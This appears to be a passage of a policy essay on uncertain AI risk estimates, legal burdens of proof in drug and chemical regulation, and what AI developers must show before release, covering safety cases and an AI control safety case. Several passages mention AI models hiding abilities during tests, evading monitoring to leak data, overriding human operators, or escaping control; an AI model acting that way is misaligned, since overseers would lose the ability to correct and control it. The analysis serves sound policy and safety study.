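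They add that a good record on ordinary questions cannot show that someone is good at estimating tiny risks. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 50 rare disasters a 1% chance and another gives each a 0.01% chance. Whichever forecaster is right, probably none of the disasters will happen, and both will look well informed. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about AI experts, who have no track record of predicting artificial general intelligence because it is a single event that has not happened yet.

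Shendruk (2026), in *Stop trusting the extinction math*, made the same complaint about the figure from Anthropic's researcher. She thinks "10%" sounds scientific and gives authority to a guess. Her article also restates "within the next decade" as "by 2030", which shows how easily people introduce errors when they repeat such numbers.

The philosopher David Thorstad criticises the arguments behind the numbers. In *Against the Singularity Hypothesis* (2024), he disputes the claim that AI will improve itself faster and faster until it far surpasses people. He argues that good ideas become harder to find as a field advances. Economists have estimated, for example, that keeping computer chips improving at their usual pace takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. He also argues that one slow step, such as running experiments or building factories, can hold up everything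 else. In blog posts, he objects that Carlsmith's report moves too quickly from the claim that power is useful for many goals to the claim that AI systems would seek enough power to disempower everyone.

Ideas may get harder to find, as Thorstad's first objection assumes, but AI could also supply many more researchers, and he has not shown that the first effect will outweigh the second. The objection matters less to Carlsmith, whose six steps do not require AI to improve itself explosively. Thorstad's complaint about the missing step is stronger because Carlsmith's estimate depends on that step, and a reader who finds it unconvincing should lower the estimate.

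Thorstad's view conflicts with that of the two computer scientists, Narayanan and Kapoor. Thorstad thinks the usual estimates are too high, which makes sense only if people can say something about how high they should be. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody can estimate the risk, nobody can say that 10% is too high.

### Deciding without an agreed number

A government that rejects every estimate still has to either allow or forbid an AI system. If its threshold for acceptable risk is 4.8% and it allows the system, it has acted as if the risk were below 4.8%.

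A regulator could combine the estimates, but the result depends on the method. The simple average of 0.12% and 20% is about 10%, which is above the threshold. Some forecasters prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives less weight to the higher figure and comes to 1.7%, below the threshold. The simple average suits a regulator who thinks one of the groups is right but cannot tell which, while the geometric mean suits one who thinks each group has seen part of the evidence. A regulator who chose the method after seeing the results could justify either decision.

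Using the whole range is often better. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of the world's output, and a safeguard would remove a tenth of the risk. The safeguard is worth $12 billion if the probability of catastrophe is 0.12%, and $2 trillion if it is 20%. Both groups should support the safeguard if it costs $5 billion, but only the concerned group should if it costs $500 billion, and in that case the government has to decide whom to believe. Counting human lives as well as lost output would raise both estimates of the safeguard's value.

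Narayanan and Kapoor prefer policies that help whether or not the danger is real. This is good advice about where to start, but a government that adopted only such policies would let the most sceptical group veto anything expensive. If the risk really is 20%, policies such as reporting accidents and funding research will not be enough, and the government will have presumed the technology safe without saying so.

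### The evidence dilemma

The *International AI Safety Report*, which Yoshua Bengio chairs, calls this problem an "evidence dilemma". Its second edition, published in February 2026, explains that AI changes quickly while evidence about its risks and about possible safeguards arrives slowly. If governments act early, they may impose measures that turn out to be useless or unnecessary. If they wait for strong evidence, people may suffer harm that earlier action would have prevented.

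Some measures make the dilemma easier. The first edition, published in 2025, mentions rules that come into force only when a specified warning sign appears, such as a model passing a test of dangerous abilities. A government can write such a rule while the danger is uncertain, and most of its burdens would take effect only if evidence of danger grows. This works if the sign appears early enough to act before the harm, but not if a model can hide the ability during tests or companies choose which tests to publish.

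Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell discuss that weakness in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). Calls for "evidence-based" policy were common in American debates about AI by 2024, when California's governor vetoed a safety bill. Casper and his co-authors object that a high standard of evidence can lead people to neglect real dangers, partly because AI companies influence which evidence exists. Companies hold much of the information, pay for much of the research, and find some harms easier to measure than others. The paper compares demands for more proof with the tactics of tobacco and fossil-fuel companies, which delayed regulation by disputing the science.

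They conclude that governments should first pass laws that produce evidence, and they list 15 goals for such laws, including registering powerful models, reporting serious incidents, giving outside researchers access and protecting whistleblowers. These laws place few limits on what a company may build. The comparison with tobacco needs care, though, because the evidence against cigarettes was already substantial. A company that asks for evidence of AI takeover may be stalling, but that evidence may also be missing.

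Rishi Bommasani and 19 co-authors, including Narayanan and the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, defended evidence-based policy in *Science* a few months later. *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy* (2025) argues that policy should both rest on scientific understanding and help create it. They want governments to encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release and protect outside researchers who look for flaws.

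The two papers' practical proposals overlap a great deal, even though the papers sound like opposing sides. Both would have governments act now to learn more, so neither treats a lack of evidence as a reason to do nothing. The main difference is that Casper and his co-authors worry that people will use the demand for evidence to delay, while Bommasani and his co-authors worry more about laws that lack a scientific basis. Laws that reveal what AI can do might also narrow the disagreement between forecasters, since the sceptics in 2023 said that demonstrations would persuade them more than theory. Governments would still need another basis for deciding about dangers that might give no warning.

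### When "evidence" means "proof"

An exchange on an online forum in early 2026 shows how a demand for evidence can turn into a burden of proof. A Finnish computer scientist complained that people who expect human-level AI soon rely on stories, home-made forecasting models and results from tests that measure something else. The scientist thought AI forecasts were as easy to manipulate as railway forecasts in their home city, where politicians who wanted a new line would produce a forecast that justified it and their opponents would produce one that did not. The reason given was that so many of the inputs to AI forecasts were guesses.

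One writer wanted costly decisions to rest on "evidence", meaning good studies that had survived criticism from other researchers. The writer argued that there was almost no evidence of catastrophic risk from AI by that standard, so people should spend their money on causes with proven benefits. The writer also criticised the *International AI Safety Report* for even considering policies based on limited evidence.

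A reader replied that this set a high burden of proof, and that nobody had shown such a burden existed. Many studies fall between careful and worthless, and a decision-maker should use them all, giving each the weight it deserves. The reader compared two shares, one almost certain to return 1–2% and another likely to return anything from 0 to 10%. The second may be the better investment even though its return is less certain.

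The writer answered that without some minimum standard, people could find "evidence" for anything, as creationists do. But giving weak evidence little weight already deals with most such claims. The writer also applied the standard to only one side, as Häggström's colleagues had. No well-tested studies show that future AI systems will be safe either, so the writer reached a decision only by treating inaction on AI as the default.

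The writer was also right that a story does not become more probable because its events follow naturally from one another, that a model built from guesses produces a guess, and that good results on programming tests are weaker evidence about other kinds of work. The writer also noted that people who choose the best-looking of many uncertain projects tend to pick one whose benefits they have overestimated. The reader agreed that they should therefore lower their most uncertain estimates before comparing them. How far to lower them depends on how uncertain they are and on what similar projects usually achieve, so a speculative project may still look best.

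The two were closer on cheap precautions. The writer was willing to prepare for hypothetical AI emergencies as part of Finland's general crisis planning, because this costs little and would help in other emergencies too. The reader suggested requiring outside audits of the companies that train the largest models, partly to learn how those models might affect society. The writer supported some regulation of this kind but doubted that it deserved charitable money. Their remaining disagreement was about how much to spend, which is hard to decide without at least a rough estimate of the risk.

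## Why do laws assign a burden of proof, and what has each default done?

An engineer who estimates a 20% chance of a national blackout can keep that estimate until new evidence arrives. A regulator reviewing a grid company's application to run a new system has less freedom, because the system is either running or not while she deliberates. If she never answers, the law has to treat her silence as approval or refusal.

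Judges face the same problem. *Burdens of Production as Unproductive* (Wright, 2022) quotes the US Supreme Court's remark in a 1986 libel case that courts will sometimes be unable to establish whether a statement is true, and that the burden of proof then decides the case. The Court put the burden on the person suing the newspaper. If newspapers had to prove everything they printed, they would leave out some true stories. The rule affects what newspapers dare to print in future, but it is not evidence about whether the disputed story is true.

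Shah and the other critics are right that a burden of proof is not itself evidence, but it can also affect what evidence people collect, and how much, because they know the rule before they decide what to look for.

### Who can prove it most cheaply?

*Allocation of Burdens* (Carolina Academic Press, 2018), a chapter of an American textbook, lists three grounds for placing a burden on one side: possession of the evidence, probability, and policy. Possession means one side can get at the facts more easily. A defendant who claims self-defence has to bring some evidence of it because he was there. Probability means a rough idea of how the world usually works. Most people are sane, so a defendant who claims insanity must raise the matter. Policy covers lawmakers' other aims. In US federal courts, the prosecution must disprove self-defence beyond reasonable doubt, while a defendant who pleads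 insanity must prove it by clear and convincing evidence, because lawmakers dislike the insanity defence.

These grounds can conflict in disputes about a new technology. The developer has the test results, which is a reason to give it the burden. But if most products of the same kind have been harmless, that is a reason to put the burden on the critics. Wright reports that American courts have no fixed rule for such conflicts and decide by policy and fairness. Each side may also hold part of the evidence. After an accident, a manufacturer can more easily explain how else it could have designed the product, and the injured person can more easily show how badly they were hurt.

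Hay, in *Allocating the Burden of Proof* (1997), looked for the arrangement that would cost society least. In his model, a court sees the evidence only if one side pays to present it. A party without the burden never pays, since it wins if nobody presents anything. A party with the burden pays only if

chance of success × amount at stake > cost of presenting the evidence

Hay asks why courts usually put the burden on the person who sues. One reason is that people can settle out of court. If the defendant had the burden and would have to spend $25 to defeat a worthless claim, he might pay up to $25 to settle it, and people would invent claims to collect the money. Another reason is that some people sue without knowing whether they are right. If both sides knew who was right and every dispute went to trial, it would be cheaper to put the burden on the defendant. Nobody would sue over a claim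 they knew was bad, and defendants would not contest good claims, so nobody would have to present any evidence.

Hay concludes that a burden does more damage if the party who bears it is probably right, finds evidence expensive to present, or has a lot at stake, and if a mistaken ruling against that party would harm society. But he assumes the evidence already exists. With a new technology, someone usually has to run a test to produce it.

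### A test that only the maker can run

Suppose a company has developed a solvent and would earn $10 million by selling it. There is a 20% chance that the solvent damages people's livers, which would do $100 million of harm. The company can find out for certain with a $1 million test. The public has neither the formula nor a laboratory, and victims could never prove in court what had made them ill. For simplicity, suppose also that only the company benefits from the solvent, and that it would have to publish the result of any test.

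| Rule | Company's average gain without the test | With the test | What the company does | Average result for society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe until shown dangerous | $10 million | $7 million | Sells without testing | Loss of $10 million |
| Dangerous until shown safe | Nothing | $7 million | Tests, and sells if the solvent is safe | Gain of $7 million |

Whether a company gains from testing a solvent depends on the law's default. If the law presumes the solvent safe, testing can only cost the company money, because it can already sell the solvent and a bad result would stop sales. If the law presumes the solvent dangerous, the company can't earn money from it without testing.

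The rule also affects what a regulator can infer when a company hasn't tested a solvent. If the law presumes safety, makers of safe and unsafe solvents alike would skip the test, so the lack of one doesn't make a solvent more suspicious. But if the law presumes danger, a maker who expected to pass would usually have tested, so the lack of a test is some evidence of a problem.

A presumption of danger does worse when tests are expensive. If the test cost $9 million, the company would abandon the solvent, since an 80% chance of earning $10 million is worth only $8 million. If the possible harm was $100 million, society would be better off without the solvent. But if the possible harm was only $10 million, the rule would lose society the $8 million that selling it untested would have been worth on average. This loss is most likely with products that have few customers, such as medicines for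 rare diseases.

A company that has to pass a test will also prefer an easy one, so somebody else must decide what counts as passing. *Burden of Proof* (Kaplow, 2012) explains how to set the standard. When courts punish past acts, a stricter standard lets more wrongdoers escape, which weakens deterrence, while a looser one discourages harmless activities. Licences and approvals are simpler because the authority directly decides whether an activity can go ahead and can apply a decision threshold.

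If a safe solvent is worth $10 million and a harmful one does $90 million more harm than good, the authority should refuse any solvent with more than a 10% chance of being harmful. A court using the ordinary civil standard would approve any solvent that was probably safe, even one with a 40% chance of being harmful. Kaplow objects that this standard ignores the size of the harms and benefits. He thinks, for example, that a driving test should demand more of someone who will carry hazardous materials.

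Kaplow notes that his analysis is the same whichever side wins by default, because the authority in his model sees the evidence either way. In Hay's model, the court sees only the evidence that somebody pays to present. The default therefore matters most where evidence is scarce and one side could produce more of it.

### Medicines

Before 1938, American companies could sell a new medicine without first showing that it was safe. In 1937 one of them sold an untested mixture of an antibacterial drug and a poisonous industrial solvent, and more than 100 people died. Congress then required companies to submit evidence of safety before they sold a new drug. But *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (Peltzman, 1973) explains that the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had at most 180 days to refuse. If it did nothing in that time, the company could start selling the drug.

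The sedative thalidomide tested this law. Taken during pregnancy, it caused severe deformities in about 10,000 babies worldwide, thousands of them in West Germany, where companies did not need official approval to sell it. In the United States, an FDA reviewer named Frances Kelsey repeatedly found the evidence from the company seeking approval inadequate, and the drug never went on sale. But the company had given it to doctors for experimental use, and 17 American children were born with deformities.

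Peltzman doubts that Congress would have passed the 1962 drug law without this scare. The law required companies to prove that a new drug was both safe and effective. It also gave the FDA control over trials on patients and removed the agency's deadline for a decision, so a drug now stayed off the market until the FDA approved it.

Econlib's *Two Thalidomide Disasters* quotes two critics, Charles Hooper and David Henderson, who say the 1962 law would have done "little or nothing" to prevent the first disaster and has caused deaths for six decades. They have a point about the law's requirement that companies prove a drug works, because thalidomide was dangerous whether or not it helped people sleep. But the law also tightened control of drug trials, through which thalidomide had reached American patients. The American experience with thalidomide is also good evidence for the older rule that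 a company had to show a drug was safe before selling it.

Peltzman tried to measure how the 1962 law affected the number of new drugs. Companies introduced an average of 41.5 drugs with new active ingredients a year from 1951 to 1962, and 16.1 a year from 1963 to 1970. Using earlier data on prescriptions and spending on doctors, he estimated that they would have introduced about 41 a year without the law. Companies introduced 13% more new drugs in the United States than in Britain in 1960–61, but only about half as many in 1966–71.

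Whether losing 25 drugs a year hurt patients depends on how useful the missing drugs would have been. Peltzman looked at how drug sales changed after launch, assuming that doctors would gradually abandon drugs that disappointed them, and checked the results against expert ratings. He found that the losses from missing good drugs far exceeded the savings from missing bad ones. He estimated that the net cost to patients was equivalent to a 5–10% tax on their medicines.

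That figure does not include injuries the law prevented, because Peltzman dealt with safety separately. It also depends on doctors' ability to notice when a drug does not work. When the FDA had experts review the drugs it had approved between 1938 and 1962, it eventually judged 1,051 of 3,443 products ineffective. Many had been on sale for decades without anyone being required to find out whether they worked. Peltzman's estimate of how many new drugs were lost is more convincing than his estimate of what they were worth. But the first estimate rests on only 15 years of data, and the number of new drugs had already fallen from 63 in 1959 to 27 just before the law passed.

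*Peltzman Revisited* (Mulligan, 2021) largely supports Peltzman with two later episodes. One concerns generic drugs, which are copies of medicines that doctors have used for years, so patients gain little from a slow review. After the FDA gave priority to competition in 2017, its approvals of generics rose from 54 to 73 a month. Drug prices had risen by 3.7% relative to other prices in the previous two years, but fell by 1.5% over the next two. They then fell faster, by 5.1%, while approvals slowed to 61 a month, so the number of approvals cannot fully explain the decline.

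In the other episode, Mulligan calculates that approving the COVID-19 vaccines quickly had enormous benefits for both health and the economy. He also points out a harm of delay that Peltzman had missed. While people wait for an approved treatment, some take remedies that the FDA does not control and that nobody has shown to be safe, so a presumption of danger can push people towards the less tested option.

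Mulligan also cites a study of the 1992 reforms that made drug companies pay fees in return for faster reviews. The study found large benefits and very little loss of safety. None of these changes moved the burden of proof. The vaccine makers, for example, still tested their products on tens of thousands of people before selling them. These episodes are stronger evidence for making officials decide faster than for letting companies sell first and test later.

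### Chemicals

Congress made nearly the opposite choice for industrial chemicals. Under the Toxic Substances Control Act of 1976, about 62,000 chemicals already in use could stay on the market unless the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) showed that they posed an unreasonable risk. The EPA could make a company test a chemical, but usually only after finding that it might be dangerous, so it needed some evidence of risk before it could require more. Congress's audit agency, the Government Accountability Office, reported that by 2005 the EPA had required tests on fewer than 200 of the 62,000 chemicals and had restricted only five chemicals or groups of chemicals.

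One of the five was asbestos, which causes cancer and other fatal lung diseases. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned almost all products that contained it. Two years later, in *Corrosion Proof Fittings v. EPA*, a federal appeals court struck down most of the ban. The judges accepted that asbestos was dangerous, but the law required the EPA to choose the "least burdensome" way of controlling a risk, and they held that it had not properly considered milder measures. They also objected that banning asbestos pipes, shingles and roof coatings would cost $200–300 million to save about seven lives.

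The objection about cost was reasonable, since a government can often save more lives for the same money elsewhere. The requirement to rule out milder measures did more lasting damage, because the EPA had to study each alternative for each use of a chemical. The agency completed no other ban of this kind before Congress changed the law in 2016.

The new law dropped the "least burdensome" test and let the EPA order companies to supply data without first finding a risk. The EPA must also decide on each new chemical before anyone can sell it. For older chemicals, officials still have to show that the risk is unreasonable. The law requires them to keep at least 20 risk evaluations going at once. If each takes three years, they will finish about seven a year, while American companies use more than 40,000 chemicals. In March 2024, more than three decades after the court's ruling, the EPA banned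 chrysotile asbestos, the only kind companies still imported.

The European Union has used both defaults. Before 2007, companies could keep selling about 100,000 older chemicals while public authorities worked out which were dangerous. The authorities selected 141 for priority assessment. A regulation called REACH then introduced the rule "no data, no market", under which anyone who makes or imports at least one tonne of a substance a year must register it and submit safety data. The requirements increase with the quantity. By the last main deadline, in May 2018, companies had registered 21,551 substances.

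This is roughly what we would expect from the solvent example, but the figure makes REACH look more effective than it is. Registering a substance does not always mean running new tests, and when the EU's chemicals agency checked files in detail, most lacked important safety information, though the agency tended to pick files that looked deficient. REACH also changed less than its slogan implies. Companies must produce the data, but in most cases the authorities still have to show that a risk is unacceptable before they can restrict a substance. In legal terms, REACH moved the burden of production but left much of the burden of persuasion where it was. Only 59 substances are on the list of those that companies need special permission to use.

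It is much harder to establish whether Europeans are healthier as a result, because most chemicals do their damage slowly and Europeans and Americans encounter many of the same ones.

Critics of the FDA say that fear of blame makes officials too cautious. Critics of the EPA say that officials are too lax, because admitting that a chemical is harmful brings lawsuits from industry and demands for action. The two American laws help to explain how these critics could both be right. Officials in both agencies have reasons to put off a difficult decision, and delay keeps a new drug off the market but allows an old chemical to stay in use.

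### How common are false alarms?

If regulators act before anyone has established harm, they will sometimes restrict things that were safe. In 2013 Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms*, a chapter for the European Environment Agency, tried to find out how often this had happened. They collected 88 cases that critics had described as false alarms, mostly from a few books. They counted a case as genuine only if regulators had acted against a suspected risk and later evidence gave at least "high confidence" (67% or more) that the risk did not exist. Their full list breaks down as follows:

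| Verdict | Cases |
|---|---|
| The risk was real | 28 |
| The evidence is still unsettled | 32 |
| Regulators never acted | 11 |
| Critics considered only part of the risk | 7 |
| Reducing one risk would increase another | 6 |
| Genuine false alarm | 4 |

One of the four was the swine flu scare of 1976. Twelve soldiers at a base in New Jersey caught a new strain that resembled the flu of 1918, and one of them died. President Ford decided to vaccinate the whole country. The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had received the vaccine by the time officials suspended the programme because of reports of a rare nerve disease. By mid-December the disease had affected 107 people and killed six.

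The other three were American too. Regulators required warning labels on saccharin, a sweetener that causes bladder cancer in rats but apparently not in people. They were slow to let companies use radiation to kill bacteria in food. In 1971 the Department of Agriculture had farmers plant extra maize because it wrongly expected a plant disease to ruin much of the harvest again.

Acting on an alarm can be sensible even if it turns out to be false. The 1957 flu had killed about 70,000 Americans, so even a 1% chance of a repeat meant 700 expected deaths. The officials' mistake may have been to ignore one adviser's cheaper option, which was to make the vaccine and store it until there was a clearer sign of an epidemic. By some accounts, the head of the programme rejected this during a coffee break because distributing the vaccine would take too long, and the full committee never discussed it.

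Hansen and Tickner conclude that fear of false alarms is misplaced. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007) first published the review in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*. Cox (2007) attacked its method in *Regulatory False Positives*, arguing that they called risks "real" on weak grounds, for example by treating regulators' deliberately pessimistic assumptions as true values and statistical associations as proof of cause. By such criteria, he says, even a nonexistent risk could count as real. Hansen and Tickner concede that the sorting was partly subjective and that other researchers might reach different totals.

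Hansen and Tickner's rule for unsettled cases matters even more. They do not count a case with disputed evidence as a false alarm, so the burden of proof falls on whoever says that regulators overreacted. Among the 28 real risks and four false alarms, the share of false alarms is one in eight. If half of the 32 unsettled cases proved harmless and half harmful, it would be almost one in three. Genetically modified organisms are among the unsettled cases, although a large review by the US National Academies in 2016 found no good evidence that food from modified crops was riskier to eat than other food. The European Environment Agency's *More or less precaution?*, a later chapter in the same volume, criticises scientists who wait for very strong evidence before accepting that something is harmful, but Hansen and Tickner made a similar demand of anyone who wanted to show that something was harmless.

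The definition also leaves out a common kind of overreaction, excessive rules against small but real risks. Critics of precaution worry about these as well as rules against imaginary risks, but Hansen and Tickner count only the second kind. Asbestos shingles pose a real risk, so they could never qualify as a false alarm, however much the EPA spent per life saved. The vaccine against measles, mumps and rubella couldn't qualify either, because regulators never restricted it, though many British parents refused it out of a mistaken fear of autism. The list also can't include a medicine that its maker gave up on before developing it. Apart from food irradiation, the costs that Peltzman tried to measure are almost entirely missing.

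The review shows that critics of regulation often call something a false alarm when the danger was real. Their supposed false alarms included acid rain, damage to the ozone layer and lung cancer from second-hand smoke. The review cannot show how often precaution goes wrong, because it covered only 88 rules that somebody had complained about, rather than a sample of all precautionary rules.

### When the first failure might be the last

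Congress passed both American drug laws in response to disasters. This kind of correction would be impossible if a technology's first serious failure permanently ended human control or human life.

A rule can also work well in ordinary cases and badly for such a technology. Suppose a presumption of danger costs $1 billion for each of 1,000 technologies, and 999 of them are harmless. The last has a 5% chance of causing $100 trillion of damage, which the rule would prevent. The rule costs $1 trillion in all and saves $5 trillion on average, but a historian who studied the first 999 cases would find only costs. Showing that AI is the last case would require separate evidence, which neither Peltzman's figures nor the 88 alleged false alarms can supply.

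An AI developer, like the maker of the solvent, can study its product more cheaply than the public can, but has little reason to look for evidence of harm if it may sell the product anyway. Drug companies can meet their burden of proof because a trial exposes a few thousand people to a medicine before millions take it, and doctors can stop the trial if patients fall ill. But nobody can run such a trial on an AI system that would be dangerous only once it was powerful enough to escape control. A "no data, no market" rule would give the developer of such a system a strong reason to produce evidence of safety, but nobody yet knows how to produce it.

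## Who must show what before an AI model is released today?

AI companies keep releasing more capable models without proof that they are safe. In most cases a company only has to satisfy itself, under a policy it wrote. In the United States it may also have to satisfy federal officials, who have not published their rules.

These arrangements differ in who must show what, to whom, and to what standard, and in what happens if nobody shows anything.

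### When a company cannot rule the danger out

The leading AI companies have policies that call for extra safeguards on models with certain dangerous abilities. A policy can require the safeguards once tests show that a model has such an ability, or it can require them unless tests show that the model lacks it.

When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, its policy required extra safeguards for any model that could significantly help someone with a basic technical education to make a chemical, biological or nuclear weapon. In one trial, people planned how to acquire a biological weapon. Those who used Claude Opus 4 scored 63% on average, and those who had only the internet scored 25%. Anthropic had clearly ruled out this level of help for every earlier model. It announced that it could no longer do so, and it applied the safeguards as a precaution, without having concluded that Claude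 Opus 4 could give that much help. The safeguards included stronger security against theft of the model and filters to block dangerous answers about weapons.

OpenAI made a similar decision that July about ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse websites and carry out tasks on its own. The company rated the system's abilities in biology "High" and applied the safeguards for that rating, while acknowledging that it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe harm.

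Both companies put the burden of proof on anyone who wanted to omit the safeguards. Suppose that, after testing, a company thinks there is a 20% chance that a model has a dangerous ability. It will release the model unguarded if it waits for evidence of danger, but will add the safeguards if it has to rule the danger out. If leaving a dangerous model unguarded is 50 times as bad as needlessly guarding a harmless one, the safeguards are worth having whenever the probability of danger is above about 2%. The stricter rule seems right here because guarding a harmless model mostly means refusing some questions from honest biologists.

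As with the solvent, the stricter rule also gives a company a reason to build better tests, because it has to keep the safeguards if its tests are poor.

But neither company held its model back. Each had to satisfy itself that safeguards were unnecessary before leaving them out. Neither could, so both released their models with safeguards. Neither company said how improbable a danger had to be to count as ruled out, so outsiders could not tell whether staff had applied the rule strictly. Once every new model falls into the "cannot rule out" group, the rule no longer distinguishes between models, and safety depends on how well the safeguards work.

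Anthropic's policy also has a threshold for AI that speeds up AI research, which is met if the company either observes such a speed-up or expects one. In a November 2026 filing for investors, Anthropic said it had met the threshold based on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what current models had done. Acting on expectations makes sense if the change could come faster than the company could respond. But outsiders can't check a company's expectations as easily as they can repeat a test.

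### Building a safety case

If a company cannot show that its model lacks dangerous abilities, it needs another reason to think releasing the model is acceptable. It can set out that reason in a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a given system is safe enough for a given use. British nuclear plants and offshore oil platforms already need safety cases.

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, divide the work for AI into six steps. For the power grid, the company would have to:

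1. Define the whole system and where it will run, including the human operators and the monitoring software.
2. List the outcomes that would be unacceptable, such as a national blackout.
3. Justify its assumptions about the setting, for example that operators can always take back control.
4. Divide the system into parts small enough to study, such as the one that forecasts demand and the one that switches power lines.
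5. Show that no part is likely to cause an unacceptable outcome by itself.
6. Show that the parts are unlikely to cause one together, for instance because many copies of a model make the same mistake on the same day.

The company would get stuck at the third step because it can't assume that operators can always take back control. The system overrode them on two nights, and nobody knows why.

For the fifth and sixth steps, Clymer and his co-authors describe four kinds of argument. A developer can argue that the model could not cause a catastrophe even if it tried, that controls such as monitoring and restricted access would stop it, or that it could cause a catastrophe but can be trusted not to. The developer can also rely on the judgement of other AI systems that have earned people's trust. The first argument is the easiest to test, but it stops working as models improve, and developers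 then have to use the others.

Korbak and colleagues worked through the argument from controls in *A sketch of an AI control safety case* (2025). In their example, a company wants to use an AI agent on its own computers and fears that the agent will leak secret data. Testers build a version of the agent that tries to leak data, and the company counts how often it gets past the controls. The company must then argue that this version is as good at leaking data as a disloyal agent would be, that the controls will work at least as well in real use, and that its estimate of the real risk from the test results is cautious.

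The claim about the testers' version is the weakest. A real model might hide its intentions better than the testers' imitation does, and the company would then underestimate the risk. Still, the safety case gives critics a specific claim to attack, which a general assurance that the model is safe would not.

A safety case can also become a formality. In 2006 a British military aircraft, a Nimrod, caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. Contractors had finished a safety case for the aircraft shortly before. Charles Haddon-Cave's official report, *The Nimrod Review* (2009), found that the work was careless and had missed the danger, largely because the people involved assumed that a type of aircraft that had flown for 30 years must be safe and treated the case as paperwork to support that conclusion.

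Clymer and his co-authors suggest that regulators could ask someone other than the developer to write a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous, and compare it with the developer's argument that the system is safe. The developer would keep the burden of proof, but the regulator would no longer depend on the developer to point out weaknesses in its own argument.

### Producing evidence before checking it

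Ajeya Cotra, who works at the testing group METR, thinks people are in too much of a hurry to verify AI companies' claims. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) writes that the companies' claims about losing control of AI are too general and imprecise to verify or disprove, and that no company makes public claims covering all the important questions. For example, if a company announced that its monitoring makes a loss of control very unlikely, an auditor would first need to know which models the company monitors, what probability it means by "very unlikely", and over what period.

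There are also no settled methods for finding out whether an AI system would try to escape human control. Companies report results on tests of good behaviour, but training may have taught the models only to do well on those tests. Cotra therefore wants companies and outside investigators to produce far more evidence before anyone sets standards. The investigators would work like scientists, proposing hypotheses about the risk and looking for ways to test them, rather than marking each claim in a company's safety case as true or false.

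She also wants them to publish as much of that evidence as they can. Companies find it hard to share details privately with competitors, so they mostly learn about each other's safety methods from what is public. Scientists outside the industry, who have less to gain from speed, could join in. Readers could also judge the investigators, which would make it harder for a company to hire a friendly one.

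Cotra is right that a regulator who demanded a complete safety case today might receive a well-written document supported by little evidence. But writing a safety case can help a company discover what evidence it lacks, as the third step did for the grid. A regulator could ask for an incomplete case with the gaps marked, and have outsiders investigate them.

METR's own work soon showed how hard it is to publish the evidence. Its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published that November, drew on the company's internal data. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and thought most of the speedup probably came from AI helping with the research. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move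 faster.

Anthropic's reason is serious, because publishing ways to speed up AI research could increase the danger that METR was investigating. But readers then have to trust METR's judgement, which Cotra hoped to avoid. The estimate is still worth more than a company's own assurance, because METR does not earn money from the models and published a finding the same month that Anthropic's August risk report had understated the acceleration. A government agency that could read the full evidence in confidence, as drug regulators do, would be a better check than either METR or the company alone.

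### California asks for a plan

In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that did not become law. It would have covered models that cost more than $100 million to train and used a very large amount of computing power. Developers could not have released such a model if there was an unreasonable risk that it would cause or help to cause a "critical harm", such as mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. They would also have had to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and hire an outside auditor every year.

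Under an earlier draft, developers had to give "reasonable assurance" that their models would not pose such a risk. Legislators changed this to "reasonable care", the ordinary standard in negligence cases. A developer can take reasonable care and still not know whether its model is dangerous, so the change made the burden much lighter for models that nobody fully understands. Neither version required developers to get the state's permission before releasing a model, but the attorney general could sue a developer that showed nothing.

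Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. He objected that it selected models by size and cost, although a small model might be just as dangerous, and that it applied whether or not anyone would use the model in a risky setting. He also worried that it would give the public a false sense of security. The first objection is fair, since cost is only a rough guide to danger, but covering more models would have addressed it.

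According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the controversy helped turn state legislators from liability towards transparency. In September 2025 Newsom signed SB 53, which requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, publish a report on each new frontier model by the time they release it, and tell the state about serious safety incidents, usually within 15 days. A company that breaks its own plan or misleads the public about the risks can be fined up to $1 million per violation.

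Under SB 53, a company must publish its safety plan and what it found, but the law sets no standard for how safe the model has to be. A company that follows a weak plan is in a better legal position than one that sometimes breaks a strict plan, which gives companies a reason to promise less. But journalists, customers and rival companies can now compare the plans.

The European Union asks for somewhat more. Most of the leading developers signed a 2025 code of practice under which a company gives the EU's AI Office a safety report by the time it puts one of the most capable models on the market, and explains why it considers the remaining risk acceptable. The company can release the model without waiting for a reply.

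Anthropic supported SB 53, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends that choice in his June 2026 essay *Policy on the AI Exponential*. He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew exactly what form the dangers would take or how to test for them, so laws written then might have created pointless paperwork and missed the worst risks. He also accepts that regulators often lack the information to make complicated economic decisions well. Transparency was supposed to produce the evidence for better laws later.

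Amodei thinks that time has come, mainly because Anthropic's model Mythos is so good at finding weaknesses in software. He now wants a system like the one for approving aircraft, in which qualified outsiders would test the largest models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could make the other three worse. The government could block a release, but only because of these dangers.

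His essay leaves it unclear whether the government could block a model if the tests were inconclusive. At one point he writes that the government should block models that "do not meet high standards of safety", which puts the burden of proof on the developer. His more detailed proposal would let the government block a model that it finds to "present unacceptable risks", which puts at least part of the burden on the government. This difference seldom matters for aircraft, because engineers know how to test a wing, but it could decide most cases where the concern is loss of control.

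Anthropic's later proposal to Congress disappointed some of its allies. In *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) criticises a leaked October draft as weaker than a bill already before the House, and thinks the draft might even make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today.

### Permission from Washington

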